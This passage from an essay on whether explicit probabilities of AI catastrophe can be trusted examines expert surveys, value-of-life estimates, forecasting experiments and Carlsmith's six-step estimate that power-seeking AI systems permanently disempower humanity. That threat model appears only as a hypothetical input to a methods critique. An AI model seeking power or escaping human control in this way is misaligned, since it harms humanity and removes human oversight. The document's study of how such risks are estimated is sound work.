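Economists and journalists more often take their figure from surveys of people who publish AI research. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the largest in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because some people gave very high answers. Some of these answers will be sincere and others may be errors of a kind that can only raise an estimate, and the mean gives both equal weight.

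In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace's team gave random subsets of respondents different versions of many questions because they knew wording would matter. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, higher than the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, even though the general outcome includes the specific one and so must be at least as probable. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

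Forecasts about timing were also inconsistent. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A different group gave even odds that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Some people dispute that the questions are so closely related, but the difference between tasks and occupations seems too small to explain a 69-year gap.

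These effects are small compared with a factor of 750,000, but none of the versions asked for odds or listed rare events, so the researchers have never faced the change that shifted the graduates' answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that researchers are much harder to sway than the public.

About 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted answered, and half of those gave a probability of 5% or more, which is only about 7.5% of everyone contacted. If everyone who didn't answer would have said less than 1%, the true median for the field would be below 1%. That assumption is extreme, and so is the opposite one, but the survey can't rule out either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares respondents with nonrespondents in a 2019 survey that had a response rate of 20%. Respondents' work was cited somewhat less, and they more often held academic jobs. The researchers saw no worrying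 bias, but a comparison of careers can't show whether nonrespondents were less afraid of AI.

In extreme cases, self-selection can outweigh every other influence on a survey's results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band before the talk, about ten times the 5% given by AI researchers, and in the 60% to 80% band afterwards. Kestin and Soares also asked respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which will have raised the answers.

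The form they used had seven bands, and the lowest, "under 5%", was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who put the risk at 1 in a million had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 4%, which is 40,000 times as large. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates after an hour's discussion and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The discussion also made the newcomers more confident in their estimates.

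### Attempts at repair

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. The panel read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The first results soon needed correcting, because the institute's *Introducing LEAP* had presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the average expert's probability of that scenario.

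*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, explains that the share of the panel an expert expects to choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. An expert who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" progress should write 30%, and so should one who is only 51% sure. The institute accepted the criticism and by December 2025 had changed the wording of its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

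The post also objects that even the slow scenario included substantial progress, such as household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that respondents could not choose "none of these". One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario. That is logically correct, but respondents who see such robots described as "slow" progress may still adjust their idea of what is normal. The same author said the panel was also testing how much framing and question format affect its answers, which is a useful check on this problem.

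The panel has also forecast nearer and more concrete dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give about a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarian rule by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. People can check that forecast within their lifetimes, and they understand percentages of that size fairly well.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk on a five-point scale of harm. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. They still gave all 24 more than a 5% chance if everyone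 took practical precautions.

"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. At the usual value of $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion in damage, a hundred times the financial threshold. The top category also had no upper limit, so it included both an expensive cyberattack and human extinction. A reader who saw only the headline could easily mistake 10% for the chance of something like the end of the world.

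The five-point scale may also have pushed the answers up. Experts had to spread their probability over five levels of harm, and someone with no idea how to do this might give each level about 20%. The highest figure for catastrophic harm was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The experts may have had good reasons for this figure, but an even split would have produced a similar one. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

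Grace has kept the older approach, repeating nearly the same survey. Her October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with the 2024 results still to come. She wrote it because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. If the survey's bias stays about the same size, comparing rounds largely cancels it out, even though repetition doesn't remove it from any single round. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. That change is better evidence about researchers' opinions than either date is about the future, though the 2023 survey also drew on more conferences and journals.

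Researchers could test question formats on risks whose true frequency is known. Karger proposes asking people how likely someone is to die from lightning or a falling refrigerator, using several formats to see which produces the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do better than others. If odds with a wide range of examples clearly did best, that would be a good reason to use them for AI too. They would help people say what they believe, though nobody could check whether a belief about extinction was right.

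### Should anyone use these numbers?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that forecasters lack the record of similar events and the well-tested theory that astronomers have for asteroids, and so must rely on personal judgement. They argue that the resulting number is a feeling in numerical form unless the forecaster has shown skill on comparable questions, which nobody can do for rare and unprecedented events.

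Even a long record of past events may not give a reliable probability of extinction. titotal takes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over some 50 years, in which the number of attacks falls steadily as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years. If the trend curved down very slightly beyond the data, the estimate would be a thousand times smaller. He wouldn't trust either estimate, and AI has no such trend to extend.

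Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine and dispute. A median of 3% from a few dozen specialists isn't such a reason, because a citizen who thinks it too high can only argue with other people's intuitions.

Karger answers that people who refuse to state a number still rely on one. Legislators who hold a hearing on extinction from AI assume that the risk is large enough to justify the time, and those who vote against a safety budget assume that the risk is small or that the money wouldn't reduce it. He argues that people find it much harder to see where they disagree when they don't state their figures.

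He is right that a decision always rests on some assumption about the risk, but that assumption needn't be a specific probability. If a life is valued at $10 million, a government that spends $100 million on AI safety need only assume that the money will save at least ten lives on average. That could be true if the risk is high but money can barely reduce it, or if the risk is low but easy to reduce. The graduates who gave 5% and then 1 in 15 million don't seem to have had a single underlying estimate, or at least none showed up in the survey.

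The two sides disagree less about policy than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk from AI were negligible. Karger tells analysts to run their calculations with both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures, and to be suspicious of any recommendation that changes. A rule that companies must report serious AI accidents would pass both tests, since it costs little and is useful whether the risk is 0.3% or 3%. Spending 1% of GDP on safety or halting development for several years would fail both, and these are also the decisions for which people most want a probability.

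## Value-of-life studies and repeated analyses: bias in the other inputs

Some of the evidence for the value of a statistical life comes from surveys in which people state what they would pay for a smaller risk of death, and their answers have much the same fault as the payments for birds. Someone who distrusts every probability of AI catastrophe might still trust this value, since governments have used it for decades and Jones could take his $10 million from official practice.

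### Paying for twice the safety

There were some good reasons for payment not to rise in proportion to the number of birds, but they mostly disappear when the benefit is a small cut in a person's own risk of dying. A cut of 2 in 10,000 is the same as two successive cuts of 1 in 10,000. A woman who pays $500 for the first is only slightly poorer afterwards and has almost as much reason to buy the second. Standard economic theory therefore predicts that she will pay nearly twice as much for twice the cut.

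An invented example shows what happens if people don't do this. One group would pay $500 each to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which implies that a life is worth $5 million. Another group would pay $600 each for a cut of 2 in 10,000, which implies $3 million. An economist who surveyed only the first group would report $5 million, and she couldn't tell from her data that a different question would have produced a different value.

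In a study published in 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham concluded that most earlier surveys were too poorly designed to detect this problem, and ran their own telephone surveys. The US Environmental Protection Agency's workshop proceedings, *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), report some of the results. In the questions about car airbags, doubling the reduction in risk raised the amount respondents said they would pay by only 23%, so the larger reduction implied a value of life nearly 40% lower. In another comparison, a 50% larger reduction raised the amount by 6%. Some of the trouble was innumeracy, since 32% of respondents didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000.

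Hammitt and Graham also tried translating each probability into minutes of a year, and it made no difference to how strongly payment responded. Pictures worked better. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, asked people what they would pay for a side-impact airbag that lowered their yearly risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Some heard that the risk was 2 in 10,000 without the airbag and others that it was 2.5, so the second group was buying twice as large a cut. Most had received a visual aid by post. It was either a ladder of familiar risks, with a linear or a logarithmic scale, or a sheet of 25,000 dots. Preliminary results from 1,104 interviews, which EPA published two years earlier, give the size of the effect:

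| Visual aid | Payment for the double cut, relative to the single one | Value of life from the double cut, relative to the single one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 55% |
| Linear scale | 1.37 | 69% |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 | 83% |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 | 96% |

If payment were proportional, the middle column would show 2 and the last would show 100%. In their final analysis, Corso and colleagues found that payment varied with the size of the cut when people had any of the three aids, but not when they had none, and that it was consistent with proportionality for the dots and the logarithmic scale. The improvement is less certain than it looks in the table, because the preliminary standard errors put the difference between the dots and no aid only on the edge of statistical significance.

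Visual and audio aids have not always been enough, either. Cropper, Krupnick and colleagues (2002), in *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, gave both to 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, who answered at a computer. Their answers still implied values of life from C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the risk reduction.

This lets researchers influence the values they find. In a paper for the EPA workshop, Alan Krupnick and his co-authors remarked that a researcher can help guarantee a "reasonable" value of life by altering the size of the risk reduction. She can do this without being dishonest. If a pilot survey gives a value of $50 million, she will suspect that people misunderstood the question and will change it, but if the pilot gives $7 million, she will think it worked.

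### From a risky job to the end of the world

US agencies use wages as well as surveys to estimate the value of a life. In theory, employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, so the agencies divide the extra pay by the extra risk of death. In 1999 EPA relied on 26 studies, most of them about risks at work, with a central value of $5.8 million in 1997 dollars.

Wage data have a great advantage in that people really receive the money. But they still depend on workers' judgement of risk, because a worker who can't tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000 has no reason to demand more pay for the second job. Economists must also separate the extra pay for danger from the extra pay for skill, noise or night shifts. The EPA's range around its central value for a life ran from $700,000 to $16.3 million, a factor of 23.

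Even a perfect wage study would measure the price of a small risk to one worker. Jones needed the price of a 1% risk to everyone, about a hundred times as large as the risks in most of this research. How much a person would pay to remove it depends on how payment grows in between. Suppose she would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, which matches his $10 million a life:

| If each doubling of the risk raises payment by | Payment to remove a 1% risk | Implied value of a life |
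|---|---|---|
| 100% (proportional) | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 92% (as with the dots) | $76,000 | $7.6 million |
| 23% (as in Hammitt and Graham's survey) | $4,000 | $400,000 |

In Jones's model, replacing $10 million with $400,000 would raise the corrected risk threshold for any spending from 2.4% to about 60%.

The last row extends an error that Hammitt and Graham found among tiny risks to a much larger one, so it isn't evidence of what people want. People may well respond more sensibly to 1%, which is easier to grasp. In the first row, $100,000 is less than 5% of the roughly $2.2 million that an average American with 40 years left will consume at $56,000 a year, so a tight budget isn't a strong objection to that figure. It is reasonable for a person's own risk of death, but it is still an extrapolation, and it doesn't resolve Chevalier's doubt about disasters that kill everyone at once.

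### When many teams analyse the same data

Critics can see what value a modeller assigns to a life. The modeller also makes dozens of smaller, less visible decisions about what to leave out, which curve to use and which cases to exclude. To find out how much these decisions matter, researchers have given many teams the same data and question.

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported the results of 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, that studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams gave their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that players with dark skin have twice the odds of getting a red card. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference. The teams used 21 different combinations of control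 variables. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs explained little of the spread, and answers also varied among the teams whose methods other analysts rated highly.

In a more unsettling study, published in 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, of which about 25% were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive and 58% neither. The organisers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. Knowing a team's expertise or expectations barely helped to predict its answer.

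A modeller who tests only her own model gets a poor idea of this kind of uncertainty. Jones ran his model 10 million times with different inputs, but every run used the same curve and made the same error of comparing ten years of benefits with one year of costs. Another team would probably have used a different curve, and might have caught the error. Someone doing a calculation about AI catastrophe also has more freedom than these teams had, because the teams had data that could contradict them.

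In both studies, analysts' beliefs predicted their results weakly at best, so the studies don't show that analysts find what they want to find. Two teams that wanted only the right answer could still disagree about whether to control for a player's position.

The best evidence for motive came later, when George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the immigration study. Teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects, and teams who opposed it tended to report more negative ones. Other participants had given lower ratings to the methods of the teams with the strongest views. This is a correlation among volunteers, and earlier research may have shaped both their politics and their methods. Still, it gives readers a reason to ask what a modeller thought about AI before choosing a curve.

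### Forecasts that people could check

Public works allow a more direct test, because forecasters estimate costs and benefits before construction and auditors can compare those estimates with the results. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected 2,062 projects and found that forecasts overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by between 50% and 200%, depending on the type of project. If a forecaster promises $1.50 in benefits for each dollar spent and overstates the ratio by 50%, the project breaks even. If the overstatement is 200%, the project returns 50 cents per dollar.

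Professionals made these forecasts using explicit arithmetic, and most of their errors were in the same direction. Random errors would have made about as many projects look too bad as too good.

Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge some weaknesses in their data. They had figures for both costs and benefits for only 327 projects, and they measured benefits in the first year, when a new railway may not yet have reached its full ridership. Well-documented projects may also differ from the rest. Benefits averaged 94% of the forecast, so most of the overstatement seems to come from underestimated costs.

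In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's earlier work on cost overruns. They argued that he measured from the decision to build, before engineers had settled the design, and that overruns are much smaller when measured from the signing of the contract. Flyvbjerg answers that the early estimate is the one that persuaded a government to go ahead. His starting point is the right one for judging calculations about AI catastrophe, which are also very early estimates.

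The record also supports the case for calculation. Once forecasters know that railways cost, say, 40% more than planned, they can add 40% to the next estimate, and the British Treasury has told officials to make adjustments of this sort since 2003. Forecasters can't adjust a feeling that a railway is worth building in the same way, because it contains no figure. But the method depends on a record of finished projects, and there is no equivalent record for AI catastrophe.

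### Pindyck's charge against climate models

Climate economists work with some data and a great deal of judgement, which makes them the closest comparison. Their integrated assessment models link emissions to temperature and temperature to lost output to estimate the cost of emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 and 2017 that these models are of little use for setting policy. In his view, the modellers choose some of the most important inputs almost arbitrarily, and the equations mislead policymakers by making the result look more precise than it is.

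He objects especially to the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, and to the damage function, which gives the loss of output at each temperature. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $249,000 today. At 4% it counts as about $20,000. Economists defend both rates, partly on moral grounds. No one has experienced a world five degrees warmer, so modellers estimate the damage by extending a curve from the small changes that people have lived through. Applying a value of life derived from risks of 1 in 10,000 to a risk of 1% is a similar extrapolation.

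Some modellers accept much of this but disagree with his conclusion. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock replied in 2017 that officials who write rules on cars and power stations need some value for emissions, and that a documented model which others can correct is better than a figure with no model behind it. John Weyant argued that the models are most useful for comparing policies and showing which assumptions matter, and that critics who treat them as forecasting tools miss this.

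Later work partly supports the modellers. When the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its estimate in 2023, it used newer research on damages to farming, health and coasts, which made the damage function less arbitrary. The discount rate still made a large difference. The cost of a tonne was $120 at a rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%.

Pindyck's alternative was to ask experts for the probability that climate change would cause an extreme loss of output, such as 20% of GDP, and to calculate from their answers. His 2019 results gave a cost of $200 a tonne or more, which fell to between $80 and $100 when he removed outliers and kept only the most confident experts. This method is more honest because it replaces a modeller's hidden judgement with the stated judgements of several hundred people. But it depends on the kind of answer that shifts when a researcher changes the questionnaire,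 and Pindyck's choice of which experts to count halved the result.

### Asking a language model

An analyst who doubts her own judgement can now ask a language model for a probability, a value or a damage curve. Language models learn from human writing, so they might have absorbed human errors. Several teams tested this in 2026, using questions about money, water and management rather than extinction.

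The study most similar to the bird survey is Alexander and Kling's *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which adapted a published survey about river pollution. It asked six models to advise a household how to vote on cleaner water at yearly taxes from $20 to $3,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a family earning $75,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some cases, but in five of eight comparisons they valued cleaning a whole region less than cleaning the local watershed inside it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that could be scored.

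Like people, a model can pass a scope test while responding only weakly to size. For a household on $75,000, Sonnet 5's answers implied a value of $462 a year for a modest improvement in one distant watershed, but extending the same improvement from the local watershed to a region about 25 times as large added only $308. A limited budget explains some of this, but the value per square mile would still vary widely, as the value per bird did in Atlanta. The newest models' values were also about four and six times the average for real households. Alexander and Kling stress that coherent answers may still be wrong.

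Comparing amounts seems to make models more sensitive to scale, as it does people. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12. When a model rated each sum separately, its ratings followed a power curve with a typical exponent of 0.2, so ten times the money produced a feeling only 1.6 times as strong. Two of the models also rated all the sums in one prompt, and their ratings became almost proportional to the amount. An analyst could try the same method by asking about 10 million, 100 million and 8 billion deaths in one prompt, though the study did not test questions about deaths.

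Having a model reason for longer looks less promising. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management problems, each with and without a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than counterparts that didn't, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. However, the test covers only fairly short reasoning, since GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average, about a paragraph, whatever the limit.

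Of the six biases in the study, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and it was strong. Mentioning a colleague's 5% before asking a model for its own probability may therefore pull its answer toward 5%. Telling the model to restate every number in the problem before answering reduced anchoring on all five relevant problems, but with so few problems the result just missed statistical significance.

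Instructions to be rational have had mixed effects. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024 on classic questions from psychology. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the three questions about gambles, they added instructions to list the outcomes, value them, weight the values by probability and add them up. Advocates of calculation recommend nearly the same procedure to people, but it didn't help the models. Summarizing the errors that Kahneman and Tversky had found and telling the models to avoid them cut the share of rational answers by about 29 points. These models are old by now, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

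A warning against bias can also reduce one error while making another worse. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised average accuracy across three models by 6.6 points on problems about framing, where the same facts appear in different words, but lowered it by 21 points on problems about giving too much weight to rewards that come soon. A calculation about AI catastrophe involves both kinds of judgement, since someone has to describe the outcome and decide how much the distant future counts. An analyst would have to check a prompt's effect on each input separately, where that is possible.

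## Experiments and forecasting tournaments: does explicit calculation improve judgement?

Biased inputs are a reason to stop calculating only if people who calculate make less accurate estimates than people who don't. Nobody can test that on AI catastrophe, but psychologists have tested it on quantities that anyone can look up, and forecasters have tested related methods on political events whose outcomes were known within months.

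### Splitting a hard question into parts

Most of the direct tests use decomposition: splitting a hard estimate into parts, estimating each part separately and then combining the results. For example, people asked how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970 may have no idea, but they can guess how many households there were, what share of them owned a Polaroid camera and how many packs each owner used, and then multiply. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested questions of this kind and concluded that accuracy may improve when people estimate the parts and a computer combines them.

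MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected decomposition to help only when the answer was a very large number that people were unsure about. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to guess each quantity directly or to estimate its parts. They scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was, so an error of 2 means double or half the right number.

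| Quantity | Right answer | Typical error, direct guess | Typical error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
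| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved the answers for five of the six large numbers, although the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. It made the answers worse for three of the four small numbers.

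MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the gain on large numbers when they describe it as a roughly 20-fold improvement. They took the median difference between the errors, so a fall from 34 to 1.7 counts as 32. If they had divided one error by the other instead, the typical error would have shrunk by a factor of between four and five, which is still a big improvement for a few minutes' work.

They also reanalysed an experiment published in 1988 by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. For six very large quantities on which people disagreed, the typical group estimate was off by a factor of 99 when people guessed directly and by a factor of 3 when they broke the question into parts. For five smaller quantities on which people mostly agreed, breaking the question into parts raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3. MacGregor and Armstrong sorted the questions into these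 groups after the results were in, so the 1994 experiment is the fairer test.

Explicit calculation probably improves estimates of large numbers because people have little feel for them and can replace them with smaller numbers they know. Researchers who study the problem also have trouble with large numbers. Armstrong's 1975 paper misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

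Decomposition seems likely to help with estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is uncertain and may be extreme, but MacGregor and Armstrong's participants estimated only sizes and counts. The researchers mention the chance of dying from botulism, about 1 in 100 million a year, as an example of an extremely small number, but they didn't test one. They also chose the parts themselves, and those parts multiply to the right answer, whereas nobody knows whether a proposed set of steps to an AI catastrophe does.

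The method also requires that people know more about the parts than about the whole. They didn't in the case of the Argentine immigrants, where they disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and multiplying the parts compounded their errors. Errors in the same direction are especially harmful. If two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high, and if six parts are, the product is almost three times the right answer. Someone who is generally gloomy or relaxed about AI will probably err in the same direction at every step.

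In statistical forecasting, too, the benefit of splitting a problem into parts depends on the conditions. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, split up series such as highway safety data, where traffic may grow while the death rate per mile falls. Splitting cut the error by more than half for series that at least partly met the paper's conditions, but made little difference for the three that didn't.

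### Missing branches and extra branches

Engineers often list the ways a system could fail in a diagram called a fault tree. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch, including a last one labelled "all other problems". Some people saw a version without several important branches, such as the ignition system. To account for the missing branches, they needed to give "all other problems" about six times the share it got from people who saw the full tree, but they gave it only about twice as much. Experienced mechanics did little better.

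People who list the routes to an AI catastrophe are likely to make the same mistake and give too little probability to whatever they left out. The list will look complete to them, as the equation for Castle Bravo did to the bomb's designers.

A longer list causes the opposite problem. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people judge an event more probable when they consider its parts separately. Students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes one at a time, their answers added up to 73%. The right figure was 92%, so splitting made the estimate more accurate. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the right figure of 8%.

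Vivid detail can inflate probability estimates. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, describes a comparison he uses to teach forecasters. Some people judge the chance of a flood in North America that kills at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years. Others judge the chance of such a flood after an earthquake makes a dam collapse. The dam version can't be more probable, since it is one way for the flood to happen, but it makes a better story, so people are tempted to rate it higher. Tetlock also warns that people who think through many scenarios can end up with probabilities that total more than 100%.

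AI researchers may have made this mistake when they rated disaster through loss of control as more probable than disaster from AI in general. Someone who carefully imagines a rogue system, an engineered virus and an automated war will probably give a higher total probability than someone who just thinks about "AI catastrophe".

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people's probability estimates are biased towards an equal share for each category. People seem to start by dividing the probability evenly among the categories they see, and then adjust too little for what they know. With two categories they start at 50% each, and with five at 20%. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. An analyst can therefore raise or lower her estimate of the probability of catastrophe by changing how finely she divides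 the alternatives, perhaps without realising it.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced the best-known decomposition of AI risk in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would take power from humanity for good. He split this into six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

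| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, very capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
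| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith used "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which might happen without mass death. An analyst therefore can't simply multiply his 5% by 8 billion lives.

Adding ten percentage points to each step's probability, with the last capped at 100%, raises the result to about 13%. Subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could confidently say whether a step's probability is 40% or 50%, yet such small changes make an eightfold difference when they all go the same way. The 2.4% threshold in the corrected version of Jones's model lies between the two results. Carlsmith said in 2022 that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

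Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that calculations of this form tend to give probabilities that are too low, and calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps, because they hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. His example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each one gave Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win.

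One unlikely event doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but there is good reason to suspect the method. A candidate who clears the first hurdle is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance of clearing the next should go up. People who assign the probabilities in advance tend to forget this.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that someone thinks AI systems are equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 20% chance of going wrong if control is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. The average chance for each is 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The right answer is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, which is 26%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because it keeps the third step at 50%, when someone who had seen the first two things go wrong should be almost sure that control is hard.

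Carlsmith stated his probabilities as conditional on the earlier steps, so he formally avoided this mistake. It is less clear that anyone can imagine being in 2060 after four unwelcome surprises and judge the fifth step from there.

The drift towards equal shares also makes the final estimate depend on the number of steps. A person who knew nothing would give each yes-or-no step about 50%. Multiplying these would give her 50% with one step, 12.5% with three and 1.6% with six, though she would know equally little in each case.

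Reluctance to use extreme probabilities lowers the product if the true probabilities are high but raises it if they are low, so it doesn't mean that Carlsmith's figure was too low. Someone who says 80% for each of six steps that deserve 95% gets 26% instead of 74%, while saying 20% for each of six steps that deserve 5% gives an answer about 4,000 times too high.

An analyst can check for the problem by calculating the chance of avoiding catastrophe instead. She might list five things that must all go right to avoid it, and give each an 80% chance. Multiplying those gives a 33% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and so a 67% chance of catastrophe. If she also finds Carlsmith's figures reasonable, she has two estimates of the risk, 5% and 67%, both made from moderate-sounding percentages. She should trust neither until she knows why they differ.

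The steps are still useful to people who distrust the final estimate. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has settled the first step can set it to 100% and get 8%. Another who thinks safe systems will be no harder to build than unsafe ones can lower the third step's probability and get almost nothing. By comparing their steps, the two can see that they disagree about how hard safety is, which they couldn't tell from "8%" and "nearly zero" alone.

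### What forecasting tournaments show

Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran tournaments in which university teams gave probabilities for political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won each year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's experiments during the first two years.

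Forecasters earned a Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities they gave and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In the first year, people working alone averaged 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's opening week. Those who had taken about 45 minutes of probability training averaged 0.40.

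The researchers assigned people to the training at random, so the training probably caused the improvement. *Developing expert political judgment* covers all four years and reports a gain of 6% to 11% in its summary, and of 12% for one year in its detailed results. The gain is modest but impressive for an hour or less of teaching, especially since it lasted for months.

But the tournament didn't compare people who calculated with people who didn't, since everyone stated numerical probabilities, and the training covered much more than arithmetic. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could explain a forecast by ticking which of ten principles they had used. When the researchers analysed the principles together, only looking up how often similar events had happened before was associated with significantly better accuracy. Forecasters chose what to tick, so this is only a correlation. If it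 does reflect what made the training work, the training would help less with forecasts of AI catastrophe, because there are no similar events to look up.

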